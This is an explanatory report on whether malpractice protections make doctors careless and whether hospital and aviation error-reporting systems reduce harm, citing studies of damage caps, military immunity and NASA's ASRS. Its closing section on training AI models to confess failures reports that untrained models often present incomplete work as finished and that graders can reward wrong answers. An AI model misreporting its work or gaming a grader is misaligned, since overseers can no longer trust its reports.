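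Charges for laboratory tests and radiology had been rising each quarter. After the program began, quarterly growth slowed by 3.7 percentage points for laboratory tests and 6.5 for radiology, relative to earlier trends and to the other hospitals. The number of scans per patient and the length of stay stopped rising. Helmchen and colleagues found no sign that the slowdown came from changes in the hospital's doctors, patients or billing.

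If radiology charges grew 6.5 points more slowly each quarter for three years, they would end up at less than half the level they would have reached on the old trend. A gap that large raises doubt about whether the old trend would have lasted. Charges that rise steeply for four years may level off without any new program, and a method based on growth rates would then give the program too much credit. The study also has only one hospital with a CRP, so anything else that happened there after 2006 could explain the result.

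Some independent evidence suggests that lawsuits affect the treatment of chest pain. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that emergency departments admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain in states and years with more malpractice claims. Avoiding unnecessary admissions could make care safer, because hospital stays can expose patients to errors and infections.

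But fewer tests can mean missed diagnoses. Suppose a hospital stops scanning 1,000 patients, of whom 990 were healthy and 10 had a dangerous condition that only a scan would reveal. It has spared 990 people an unnecessary test and put 10 at risk. Charges would fall by the same amount if all 1,000 had been healthy. Helmchen and colleagues called for more research into whether the reduction was appropriate. Researchers could check by counting how many patients returned with a heart attack soon after going home.

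### A link that is still "largely theoretical"

In 2018, Thomas Gallagher said at a briefing that the connection between CRPs and patient safety was "largely theoretical", according to Fierce Healthcare. As an advocate of the programs, he had little reason to understate the evidence. He and his colleagues listed the link with safety among five questions researchers still had to answer.

The 2024 rapid review *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims against doctors* included 18 studies of interventions to reduce complaints and claims. It would also have recorded effects on patients' health, but none of the studies examined outcomes such as death or illness. Fourteen of the 18 were before-and-after studies without a control group. The review would have missed a study that measured injuries but not complaints or claims, so it doesn't prove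 that no such research exists.

Newer research on deaths also can't show whether the CRP prevented any. Lodato and colleagues matched each of 236 unexpected deaths with ten expected ones to find out which patients were most at risk. Their findings can help a hospital decide which patients to watch more closely. The researchers also acknowledge that deciding whether a death was unexpected is subjective.

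Benjamin and Gallagher point out that most harm comes from failures of teams and systems, not from one person's actions. If so, the careful doctor in the earlier examples represents only part of the problem, and a hospital may gain more from fixing its systems than it loses if individual staff become less careful.

### How many patients a study would need

Researchers might have found no reduction in harm because they studied too few patients. Up to 10% of hospital patients experience an adverse event, according to the rapid review. If about 43% of that harm is preventable, as the inspector general's reviewers judged, then up to about 4% of patients suffer preventable harm. A reform that cut preventable harm by 10% would lower a 4% rate to 3.6%.

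The number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the reform. The number 7.84 is chosen so that the study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. With rates of 4% and 3.6%, the study needs about 36,000 patients before the reform and 36,000 after it.

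That is enough only for a simple before-and-after comparison. A difference-in-differences study also measures the change at hospitals without the reform, so it needs four groups. Each group has to be about twice as large because the extra comparison adds random error. The total is about 294,000 patients.

Harm rates also rise and fall at individual hospitals, for example when experienced nurses leave. Suppose these swings account for just 0.1% of the variation in harm between patients, and reviewers read 1,000 records per hospital in each period. The study would then need about twice as many records, or 590,000, from roughly 147 hospitals with the reform and 147 without it. At half an hour per record, one full-time reviewer would need about 150 years to read them all.

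A study that used a broader definition of harm would need fewer patients. If a quarter of patients suffered some harm and 43% of it was preventable, a before-and-after study would need about 12,000 patients in each period instead of 36,000. But the extra cases would mostly be less serious, and reviewers may disagree about them more often.

As a rough guide, a study that counts events needs about 1,500 preventable injuries before the reform to reliably detect a 10% reduction after it. The Massachusetts program reviewed 989 events in three years, and reviewers judged that 247 of them, about a quarter, involved substandard care. At that pace, the six hospitals would need about 18 years of data before the reform and almost as many after it. A comparison of the three years before the reform with the three years after would miss a real 10% reduction about four times out of five.

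Large effects are much easier to detect. If a CRP reduced preventable harm by 44%, the fall that MedStar reported for serious events, a before-and-after study would need only about 1,500 patients in each period to detect it. A study with comparison hospitals would need about 14,000 in total, plus some more to allow for fluctuations at individual hospitals. If results like MedStar's were common, several health systems working together could confirm them with a study of that size and independent chart review.

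### What a null result would mean

A null result means that researchers found no statistically significant change. How large a change it rules out depends on the size of the study. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 records from before a reform and 2,000 from after it, and find preventable harm in 4% of patients both times. The margin of error for the change in harm would be about 30% in either direction. The reform almost certainly did not cut harm by 44%, but it could have cut or increased it by 20%. With 36,000 records from each period, the margin would shrink to about 7%, and the researchers could reasonably rule out a 10% change.

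Even a very precise null result would not show that protecting disclosure does not change how people behave. If a hospital learned enough from disclosed errors to prevent 10% of them, but its staff became careless enough to make 11% more, the total would stay almost the same. The hospital could still try to reduce errors by restoring caution while keeping what it had learned. Researchers could look for the two effects separately, because learning should mainly reduce errors whose causes the hospital has investigated and fixed, while carelessness should also increase errors it has never investigated.

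A null result might also mean that hospitals never properly implemented the reform. *Ensuring successful implementation of communication-and-resolution programmes* (Mello, Roche and colleagues, 2020) notes that many organizations have struggled to introduce CRPs as smoothly as the pioneers did. In the demonstration project that McDonald described, only one of nine community hospitals succeeded.

Suppose a working CRP reduces preventable harm by 10%, but researchers study nine equally large hospitals and only one has a working program. Average harm across the nine would fall by 1.1%. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a reduction one-ninth as large would take about 81 times as many patients, or nearly 3 million in each period. The researchers could avoid most of this problem by recording how often each hospital disclosed errors, investigated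 them and carried out the improvements it had promised.

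## How much carefulness depends on the threat of being sued

Apology laws and CRPs leave patients free to sue, so studies of them are a weak test of whether doctors become careless when they face less liability for errors. Many US states also limit how much a patient can win, and some patients in US military hospitals can't sue at all. Most studies of these stronger protections find little or no change in harm to patients, but a few find more injuries. The studies are also better at ruling out large increases than small ones.

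### What a damage cap removes

A malpractice award can include economic damages, which cover losses such as income and medical bills, and non-economic damages, which cover pain, suffering and similar losses. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) reports that non-economic damages make up more than half of a typical award. By 2014, nearly 30 states had capped them, with limits such as $250,000 in California and $750,000 in Wisconsin.

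A cap can also discourage lawsuits, because patients and their lawyers have less to gain. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 findings on malpractice reforms. They counted 13 findings from studies that tracked claims, insurance premiums or doctors' sense of risk before and after states adopted caps or broader reforms. Ten of the 13 showed a fall in malpractice risk, and none showed a rise. Research on apology laws has produced less consistent results, so if weaker liability makes doctors careless, the effect should be easier to see after a cap than after an apology law.

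### More injuries in five states

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable complications became more common in hospitals after states capped malpractice damages. Zabinski and Black compared hospitals in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with hospitals in states that did not. They used the federal Patient Safety Indicators, which count complications of surgery, childbirth and other procedures from hospital discharge records. Like chart review, these counts depend on what staff write in the records but not on incident reports.

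Preventable adverse events became more common after the caps. An early abstract, which the consumer group Public Citizen quotes in a blog post, describes a general decline in patient safety. The published article claims only that certain non-fatal measures got worse. Deaths did not increase. Relias Media gives the obvious explanation, that clinicians relax when they know the consequences are limited.

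Injuries could increase after a cap without any doctor becoming less careful. Frakes and Jena point out that liability may affect how much surgery hospitals do, so the patients in the data may differ before and after a cap. Caps also seem to attract doctors to a state, and some of the newcomers may be less skilled. Only five states adopted caps, so a local change in one or two of them could also affect the result.

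An earlier study of childbirth also found evidence of deterrence. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and Macleod, 2006) used US birth records from 1989 to 2001 and found that caps on damages increased both complications of labor and caesarean sections. Limiting the "deep pockets" rule reduced both. That rule lets a patient collect the whole award from any one of several defendants, such as a wealthy hospital. Limiting it leaves the obstetrician responsible for more of the cost, which may encourage more care.

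Other research supports the second finding better than the first. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results in which limiting the deep pockets rule improved obstetric outcomes, three in which it had no clear effect, and none in which it made outcomes worse. This matters for CRPs like Michigan's because they shift responsibility in the opposite direction, from the doctor to the hospital.

### Five measures of harm from 1979 to 2005

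Most states that have caps adopted them in the 1980s, before Currie and Macleod's data begin. Frakes and Jena therefore used a national sample of hospital records from 1979 to 2005, which covers many more changes in the law. They used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of caps on five measures of harm.

The second column below gives their basic estimates. The third gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the largest increase consistent with the data. For the last column, they estimated how much of an average jury verdict each state's cap would remove, then projected the effect of removing the entire verdict.

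| Measure of harm | Estimated change after a cap | Upper limit after a cap | Upper limit if verdicts fell to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | +0.8% | +6.6% | +17.1% |
| Hospital stays that good outpatient care could have avoided | +0.3% | +4.9% | +9.3% |
| The same, counting only conditions that nearly always require admission | −0.5% | +4.3% | +6.1% |
| Injuries to mothers during childbirth | −2.2% | +5.7% | +33.3% |
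| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2% | +6.9% | +16.0% |

None of the estimated changes is statistically significant. (For deaths, the paper's introduction gives a limit of 2% instead of 6.6%.) When Frakes and Jena added more controls and allowed each state its own trend, the estimates ranged from a 3.8% fall in deaths to a 4.2% rise in delivery complications. So a typical cap probably doesn't increase these kinds of harm by 10%, but it could increase them by 3 or 4%.

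The last column is much less reassuring. The central estimates behind it are all zero or slightly negative, but the limits are wide because the calculation extrapolates the effect of partial caps to a situation that no state in the data experienced.

Frakes and Jena also looked at cancer screening, using surveys from 1987 to 2008. Patients often sue over missed cancers, so doctors who fear lawsuits have a strong reason to offer screening. The estimated effects of caps on damages were close to zero. The pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals correspond to drops in screening of 0.2% to 4%, depending on the test.

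Frakes and Jena's published version, from 2016, also reports no evidence that care got worse after caps.

### Fewer heart procedures, but no more deaths

Evidence from heart patients suggests that doctors do pay attention to caps, so inattention may not explain these results. Avraham and Schanzenbach (2014), in *The impact of tort reform on intensity of treatment*, studied almost 1.5 million patients treated for heart attacks from 1998 to 2009. Eight states adopted or abandoned a cap during that period. The study used the same national database as McMichael's study of apology laws.

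After a cap on damages, the share of patients who had angioplasty or bypass surgery fell by 1.25 to 2 percentage points, from an average of 41%. McMichael found no clear change in this share after apology laws. Doctors apparently change how they treat patients when liability falls by enough.

The drop was entirely in angioplasty. Bypass surgery, which is riskier and more profitable, increased by about half a percentage point, mainly among insured patients and where doctors had a real choice between the two procedures. Avraham and Schanzenbach think that weaker liability left some doctors freer to choose the treatment that paid better. Unnecessary surgery is a form of harm even when the doctor performs it carefully.

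To see whether patients fared worse, the researchers used death certificates from 1990 to 2009, which include deaths outside the hospital. Caps were associated with 3.3 fewer deaths from coronary heart disease per 100,000 people aged 45 to 90, compared with an average of 240. The standard error was 5.1, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 3%. Deaths among people aged 45 to 65 fell significantly in the basic analysis, but not after the researchers allowed for state trends.

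This is good evidence that caps did not cause a large increase in heart deaths. Like McMichael's study, it is weaker evidence about errors, because errors cause few of these deaths.

### Military patients who cannot sue

The US military health system offers a more extreme test. Active-duty service members can't sue for malpractice over care from military doctors on a base, but they can sue over care at a civilian hospital. Their family members can sue over care at the same base hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate the effect of removing the threat of a lawsuit.

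Suppose service members receive $9,300 of care per stay on base and $10,000 off base, while family members receive $9,800 and $10,000. Care on base is then 7% cheaper for service members and 2% cheaper for family members. The 2% reflects general differences between the hospitals, so the remaining 5 percentage points are the effect of immunity.

Frakes and Gruber analyzed records from 2003 to 2013 and found an effect of about that size. They found a similar effect when 15 military hospitals closed, which sent more service members to civilian hospitals, where they could sue. Immunity reduced diagnostic testing by 22%, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018).

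Frakes and Gruber also examined deaths and readmissions and found no measurable harm to patients who could not sue. But serious outcomes were rare in this young and fairly healthy population. According to their appendix, 0.47% of patients died within 90 days and 1.54% had a patient safety incident. A 10% increase in each would mean one more death in about 2,100 hospital stays and one more safety incident in about 650. Even with 2.5 million stays in the data, increases that small could be hard to distinguish from other differences between the groups.

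Many doctors on base treat both service members and their families. If they develop one set of habits for everyone, the comparison will understate the effect of immunity. Military doctors are also more likely than other doctors to earn a salary, so they may have less financial reason to order tests.

New Zealand replaced most malpractice lawsuits in the 1970s with no-fault compensation, which pays injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence. The effect on injuries is hard to isolate because the law changed for the whole country at once, leaving no region for comparison, and injury rates differ between countries for many reasons. The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* included no-fault programs, but it examined effects on costs and litigation, not on injuries.

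### Defensive tests and useful precautions

Fear of a lawsuit can lead a doctor to protect the patient by checking a drug dose that might be wrong, or to order a scan that won't affect treatment and mainly protects the doctor. If liability weakens and doctors do less of both, a study of spending will show the two reductions as a single fall in the amount of care.

The military results suggest that many of the missing tests had little value, since patients had 22% fewer tests and did not measurably suffer. The heart results suggest the same about angioplasty. Zabinski and Black, by contrast, measured injuries directly. Fewer unnecessary scans would not normally cause more complications after surgery, so their findings are harder to explain as a reduction in defensive medicine.

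Liability can also discourage treatment. In *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, Frakes and Gruber found that military doctors performed more caesareans on patients who could not sue (about 4% more, according to MIT News), again with no measurable harm. Gruber's explanation is that doctors who worry about being blamed for something they did may choose to do less. We therefore can't tell from the amount of treatment whether doctors have become more or less careful.

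Damage caps have had inconsistent effects on testing. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite one study in which caps reduced X-ray orders and another in which they increased spending on imaging. A cap limits what a patient can win, but the doctor may still face months of litigation. If doctors order tests mainly to avoid litigation, a cap gives them little reason to stop, but immunity does give them a reason.

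### Why the threat of a lawsuit may do little

One reason is that most doctors are fully insured against malpractice payments, so a smaller award mainly saves the insurer money. Doctors still bear the stress, lost time and damage to their reputation, and a cap affects these only if it prevents a lawsuit.

Most injured patients also never make a claim. Engstrom puts the share who do at 2 to 3%, and Courtemanche and Garuccio report that more than 70% of lawsuits against physicians end without a payment. Extra care that prevents 100 injuries will therefore prevent two or three claims, and probably fewer than one payment.

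Lawsuits are also a poor guide to who made a mistake. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law*, a 2010 article, describes research in which insurers paid many invalid claims and payments may have depended more on the severity of the injury than on the quality of care. Suppose a doctor faces ten claims over a career, six after errors and four after bad luck. If the doctor made half as many errors, the claims would fall only to seven.

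Frakes and Jena offer another explanation. Courts usually judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do. If every doctor in a town skips a useful precaution, a patient harmed as a result will probably lose in court, however large the potential award. Under this standard, liability improves care only when doctors aren't sure what a court will consider customary and do a little extra to be safe. Reducing awards can remove only that extra care.

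They tested this idea by studying about 14 states that stopped judging doctors by local custom and began using a national standard. Where care had been worse than average, the new standard required improvement, and all five measures of harm fell, by 9% to 42% in the analysis with the most controls. Where care had been better than average, the new standard required less, but harm did not consistently increase. Three measures fell slightly, while deaths rose by about 5% and delivery complications by 11%.

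These effects are far larger than any Frakes and Jena found for caps, but some of the improvement may have other causes. States with unusually poor results tend to move toward the average anyway, although they found that the improvement began only after the law changed. Doctors may also have learned better practices from the new standard without becoming more afraid of lawsuits. Still, the results suggest that doctors respond more to a clear demand for better care than to the size of the penalty.

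No malpractice reform affects doctors' other reasons to be careful. Doctors generally want their patients to recover, and a careless doctor can lose a job or a license without being sued.

These points explain why liability may have small effects, but not why Zabinski and Black found more injuries when others did not. Hospitals may respond to liability more than individual doctors do. Avraham and Schanzenbach note that hospitals face significant liability and strongly influence standards of practice. If a cap leads a hospital to spend less on safety, complications on its wards may increase, while measures that depend on outpatient care, such as cancer screening, stay the same.

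Studies of deaths could also miss a rise in lesser injuries. Courtemanche and Garuccio found that most studies show no clear change in patient outcomes after caps. Two studies found fewer accidental deaths. But one found more deaths from medical and surgical complications, which reflect errors more closely than most other deaths do. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals benefit from lower malpractice costs, but the review includes these unfavorable results.

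### How much harm could increase

A reasonable estimate is that a typical damage cap increases harm by between 0% and about 7%. The upper figure comes from Frakes and Jena's confidence limits, and their central estimates are close to zero. Zabinski and Black's findings give reason not to assume the effect is zero, and some non-fatal injuries may increase by more than 7%.

The previous section's high estimate was that about 40 in every 1,000 hospital patients suffer preventable harm. A 7% increase would add about 3 more. A hospital could offset that increase by learning enough from disclosed errors to prevent one in 15 of these injuries. In the earlier example of a doctor with complete immunity, the hospital had to prevent more than half.

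However, the increase in errors could be larger than the increase in harm, because some harm isn't caused by errors. If 43% of the harm in a study is preventable and the rest stays constant, a 7% increase in all harm would require a 16% increase in preventable harm. Frakes and Jena chose measures that reflect the quality of care, which should reduce this problem but can't eliminate it.

The range applies best to protections that lower the cost of lawsuits without ending them. Apology laws probably reduce that cost by less than a cap does, if they reduce it at all, so any carelessness they cause should be toward the low end. The range is also somewhat useful for hospitals with CRPs, which still pay for their errors but may pay less. It is less useful for predicting how individual doctors in a CRP will behave if the hospital settles in its own name and keeps them out of the national database.

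There is no reliable upper limit on the effect of complete immunity from lawsuits. The military study found no measurable harm, but its patients were unusually healthy, and Frakes and Jena's projections allow for increases of 6% to 33%. In all of these studies, doctors still faced other consequences for poor care, such as discipline by an employer or a licensing board. A policy that also protected them from those consequences could have a much larger effect on how careful they are.

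## Whether protected reports lead to fewer errors

Even if weaker liability makes care slightly more dangerous, a hospital can still become safer overall by learning enough from the errors its staff disclose. Protected reports lead to specific fixes, such as a corrected chart. But there is no good evidence that any reporting system has lowered an overall error rate, and in both aviation and medicine the process often fails after someone files a report.

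### What pilots get for reporting

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and can punish them, funds the system, but NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, has run it since 1976.

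Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA removes anything from a report that could identify the people involved, and the FAA may not use the report to punish them. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record a finding against the pilot, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if they can prove they sent NASA a report within 10 days.

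This waiver applies only to inadvertent violations. It does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence, and NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The pilot must also have no violation on record from the previous five years. NASA (2023) tells pilots they can use the waiver only once in five years but can report as often as they like.

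These terms avoid the problem of private errors, which the doctor in the earlier example would hide rather than pay a fee to report. A pilot pays nothing to report a private error and gains some protection if the FAA finds out about it later.

The waiver weakens deterrence. Suppose a suspension does 100 points of harm to a pilot, who has a 20% chance of facing another one within five years. Using the waiver avoids that harm now but leaves the pilot unprotected for five years, an expected loss of 20 points. The five-year limit therefore preserves only a fifth of the original penalty. But pilots also have a strong reason to be careful that doctors lack, because they are on the plane. Even if the waiver has not made pilots careless, a similar one could have a different effect in a hospital.

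### From a report to a corrected chart

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for details before returning the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, which serves as a receipt. NASA then destroys the original. If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever has the power to fix it.

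One alert from 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, at a navigation beacon called Gipper. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the loop, so a pilot who followed the chart correctly could have turned a different way than the controller expected. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy, told the Chicago control center and expected to correct the charts by October 5. Because the error affected everyone who used the chart, a single report could protect pilots who had never noticed it.

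Other alerts achieve less. After an alert about ramp procedures in Charlotte, the airport concluded that a ramp controller had given a crew incorrect instructions, and it promised to work with controllers on accuracy. That may help for a while, but the next controller could still make the same mistake.

NASA has issued about 8,150 alerts from more than 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280. Many of the other reports contribute to research, a public database and a monthly newsletter. But NASA can't correct a chart itself. It also does not verify the reports it receives, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

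### More reports and fewer fatal crashes

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Over the same decades, fatal airline crashes in the United States became much rarer. Before a collision near Washington in January 2025, the country had gone more than 23 years without a crash as deadly.

This doesn't show that the reports prevented crashes, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The system began nationwide all at once, so there is no comparison group, and flying changed in many other ways. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* credits technology, operating practices, regulation and a professional workforce for the industry's safety. Researchers can't isolate the system's effect by subtracting those improvements, because some of them drew on the reports. For example, NASA says that ASRS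 contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight.

Short-term changes in the number of reports are even less informative. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* relays NASA's view that the 2023 surge was a good sign, but most of it was a recovery from the pandemic, when far fewer planes were flying. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter and business aviation, is more cautious, concluding that its own program's reports can direct attention to where risk is concentrated but can't yet measure how much the risk has changed.

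The total number of errors also doesn't show whether their severity changed. In 2025, the FAA recorded slightly fewer runway incursions, in which a plane, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway, but the most serious ones rose by 44% (Ryan, 2026, *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*).

### Fifteen thousand close encounters near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then examined safety data from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial plane had come close to each other near the airport (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of them, or about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

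NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA did not analyze the data sufficiently or act in time. The FAA had also failed to act when local controllers and helicopter operators raised concerns.

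According to the Washington Examiner, the FAA missed the pattern because it mostly reviewed the encounters one at a time and asked whether anyone had broken a rule. A helicopter could follow every rule and still pass directly beneath planes that were about to land, so this approach was bound to miss a badly designed route. NTSB staff also found that FAA employees feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". More protection might have eased those problems, but the FAA already had thousands of warnings.

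In 1974, a warning that could have saved Flight 514 was not shared outside one airline, and fifty years later the regulator had the warnings but didn't use them.

*FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October 2026 FAA order that generally exempts material shared through a government-industry safety partnership from public records requests. The exemption doesn't cover possible crimes, falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse. Companies may share more as a result, but outsiders will find it harder to notice a danger that the FAA has overlooked, unless the agency chooses to release the data without names.

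### What becomes of hospital reports

Hospitals start with much less complete information about errors. Reviews of patient charts showed that their reporting systems captured about half of harm events in the 2018 US sample and about one in ninety potentially serious prescribing errors in the Australian children's hospitals.

Anonymity doesn't guarantee that people will report either. *Ten years of online incident reporting and learning using CPiRLS* (Thomas, Swait and Finch, 2023) examines an anonymous system for chiropractors, mostly in the United Kingdom. The system received 268 reports in ten years, although soreness, dizziness and similar effects follow roughly 30 to 50% of manual treatments for spinal pain. The researchers add that earlier work had not established that incident reporting improves patient outcomes.

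England's National Health Service has collected incident reports nationally since 2003. Louch, Macrae and colleagues (2025), in *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, reviewed 19 studies of how the service handled incidents before it adopted a new framework in 2022. One of the studies surveyed 267 staff at five hospitals, a third of whom had never reported an incident. Those who had reported one gave these answers:

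| Experience after filing a report | Share of reporters |
|---|---|
| Received feedback | 28% |
| Felt that the main problem had been resolved | 33% |
| Noticed similar incidents again | 60% |

These are staff impressions from a small number of hospitals, not counts of errors. A similar incident can also happen again even after a fix has made it less common. But if most reporters hear nothing back, they have little reason to keep reporting, and other studies in the review found that a lack of feedback discouraged staff.

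The investigations had weaknesses too. Macrae complained in 2016 that health services "collect too much and do too little". At one large hospital organization, 22 investigations produced an average of 3.5 actions each, but only 30% of the actions focused on the system. Discussions focused more on what had gone wrong in the particular case than on why. Of 222 hospital organizations that published reports on patient deaths, 106 had shared or planned to share the lessons internally, but only 17 had shared or planned to share them externally.

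### Why hospital reviews prevent so little harm

The study *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* helps explain what goes wrong after a report. Its researchers interviewed 110 people, 99 in Australia, and surveyed most of them. Many worked in patient safety, so they were criticizing a process they helped run.

Of those surveyed, 95% considered reviews a valuable use of resources, but only 36% agreed that the recommendations led to real improvements in patient safety, and 42% disagreed that hospitals reliably carried out the recommendations. The answers depend on the wording, since 68% agreed that actions taken after investigations prevent similar incidents. These percentages don't measure harm, but interviewees described specific ways that useful findings get lost.

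Participants felt that executives often weakened recommendations that would cost money or embarrass the organization. Review teams learned to expect this and stopped proposing ambitious changes, a pattern the researchers call "learned powerlessness". Instead, they recommended more training or a revised policy, which executives would approve but which often changed little. Deadlines made this worse. One participant wanted an extra month to write recommendations after the 60 days allowed for a review.

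Even a sound recommendation might never be carried out. A participant from Queensland described a dashboard that showed when staff had signed off on each change, but an internal audit found that nobody was properly checking whether the changes had been made. Other participants said that hospitals spent more time and money on reviews than on acting on the results. Investigating more incidents under this system could leave even less time to fix their causes.

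### Just culture

A "just culture" lets people report honest errors without punishment, such as a nurse misreading one of two nearly identical labels, but it doesn't protect reckless acts, such as a nurse working drunk. Someone who takes a common shortcut falls in between, and the usual response is to coach them and find out why the shortcut is tempting.

Basing the penalty on how carefully someone behaved, rather than on whether an error occurred, addresses moral hazard. In the doctor example, double-checking loses the doctor 2 points and cuts errors from 10% to 5%. Suppose the hospital forgives errors that happen despite a double-check and deducts 40 points for reported errors that happen without one. It still deducts 100 for any hidden error it discovers.

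As before, half of the errors happen in plain view, where the hospital discovers 90%, and half in private, where it discovers 10%. A doctor who skipped the check would report the visible errors, for a penalty of 40 points each, and hide the private ones, for an expected penalty of 10. These average 25 points, so skipping the check carries an expected penalty of 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 points per case. That is more than the burden of checking, so the doctor checks, and can then report every error without penalty, including the private ones. Neither a fee nor immunity could get the doctor both to check and to report every error.

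The result depends on how well the hospital can tell whether a doctor was careful. If it wrongly blames careful doctors more than a quarter of the time, they lose more than 0.25 × 40 = 10 points on average by reporting a private error, so they do better to hide it. Above that rate, double-checking also stops being worthwhile because it no longer protects them enough. A hospital that promises a just culture but investigates badly could end up with fewer reports and less double-checking.

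There is little evidence on whether just culture works this way in practice. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published since 2021. Forty measured clinicians' distress or recovery after an incident, and clinicians generally fared better in supportive, nonpunitive workplaces. Only five studies measured other safety outcomes, and one measured disclosure. None followed staff over time to see whether they reported more incidents.

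The review was mainly about clinicians affected by incidents, so its search was likely to find more research on distress than on errors. It also excluded anything published before 2021. The few safety results it found are weak. In the disclosure study, nurses who rated their hospital's safety culture higher were more likely to have apologized to patients or families, but the study was a survey, so it can't show whether the culture caused the apologies.

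Another study evaluated a framework that combined just culture with support for staff, patients and families. The number of recommendations per incident rose from 1.9 to 3.9. The share with a plan to verify that the change had happened rose from 65% to 96%, which addresses one of the problems in Australian hospitals. But auditors still rated 61% of the new recommendations as weak.

The closest evidence on harm comes from a support program for intensive-care nurses that included mindfulness training and less punitive management. Recorded adverse events fell from 50 to 33. But the program also changed how staff reported events, and the researchers compared different years without adjusting for the number of patients. The fall could reflect safer care, fewer patients or a change in what staff recorded.

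### When reports are likely to reduce errors

Protection matters most for rare problems, because staff will probably report a common one eventually. Suppose a confusing label causes 20 errors a year and staff report 5% of errors. If reports are independent, the chance that the hospital receives at least one report about the label within a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Doubling the reporting rate to 10% raises that chance to 88%.

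A hospital that fixes 30% of the problems it hears about would fix 19% of problems like this one at the lower reporting rate and 26% at the higher rate. If it kept the lower reporting rate but fixed 60% of the problems it heard about, it would fix 38%. For a problem that causes only two errors a year, doubling the reporting rate would help about as much as doubling the share of reported problems that get fixed. A hospital with a backlog of unused reports would therefore usually gain more from acting on them than from offering more protection.

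Who analyzes the reports also matters. NASA does not let its analysts hold jobs with the FAA or airlines, so they have little reason to play down a problem. In Australian hospitals, a line manager may confirm how serious an incident was, which some participants in the 2025 study saw as a conflict of interest. An accurate rating may make the manager's own ward look bad.

Independent analysts still need someone with the power to act on their findings. The Gipper alert worked because it reached the FAA office responsible for the charts. The helicopter route near Washington needed a larger change, and the FAA did not make it. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) adds that organizations must share what they learn quickly enough to prevent the next event. Hospitals could assign each recommendation to a senior post with a budget and later check on the ward whether the change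 happened.

People who report errors also need to see results. Once NASA has erased pilots' names from their reports, it can't tell them individually what came of those reports. But its newsletter, which draws on such reports, is read more than 1.5 million times a year. Hospitals usually know who filed a report, so they could reply directly.

Finally, immunity needs limits, but hospitals can't simply copy aviation's. The ASRS waiver excludes accidents, so a pilot who makes a small slip loses protection if the plane crashes. Aviation can exclude accidents because the NTSB investigates them whether or not the pilot reports them. Few hospitals can call on an outside investigator for every serious injury, and excluding injuries from protection would discourage reports of the errors they most need to understand. Hospitals would do better to exclude reckless or deliberate conduct and investigate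 carefully enough to recognize it.

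## AI confession channels: how they are trained and how much they disclose

An AI developer can go further than a hospital that promises not to punish nurses for reporting errors. It can reward a model for admitting a failure and let the model keep the reward it earned for the failed answer. In OpenAI's tests, a model trained this way usually admitted misbehavior unless it was confused about what it had done. Models without such training often present incomplete work as finished, and how often they admit a failure can depend on incidental details of how they were trained.

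### How training can reward a wrong answer

The grader in reinforcement learning may be a program, such as a set of tests for code, or another model. The model being trained typically writes several answers to each task, and training reinforces those that score above average. If the grader marks a wrong answer as correct, training reinforces it as strongly as a correct one.

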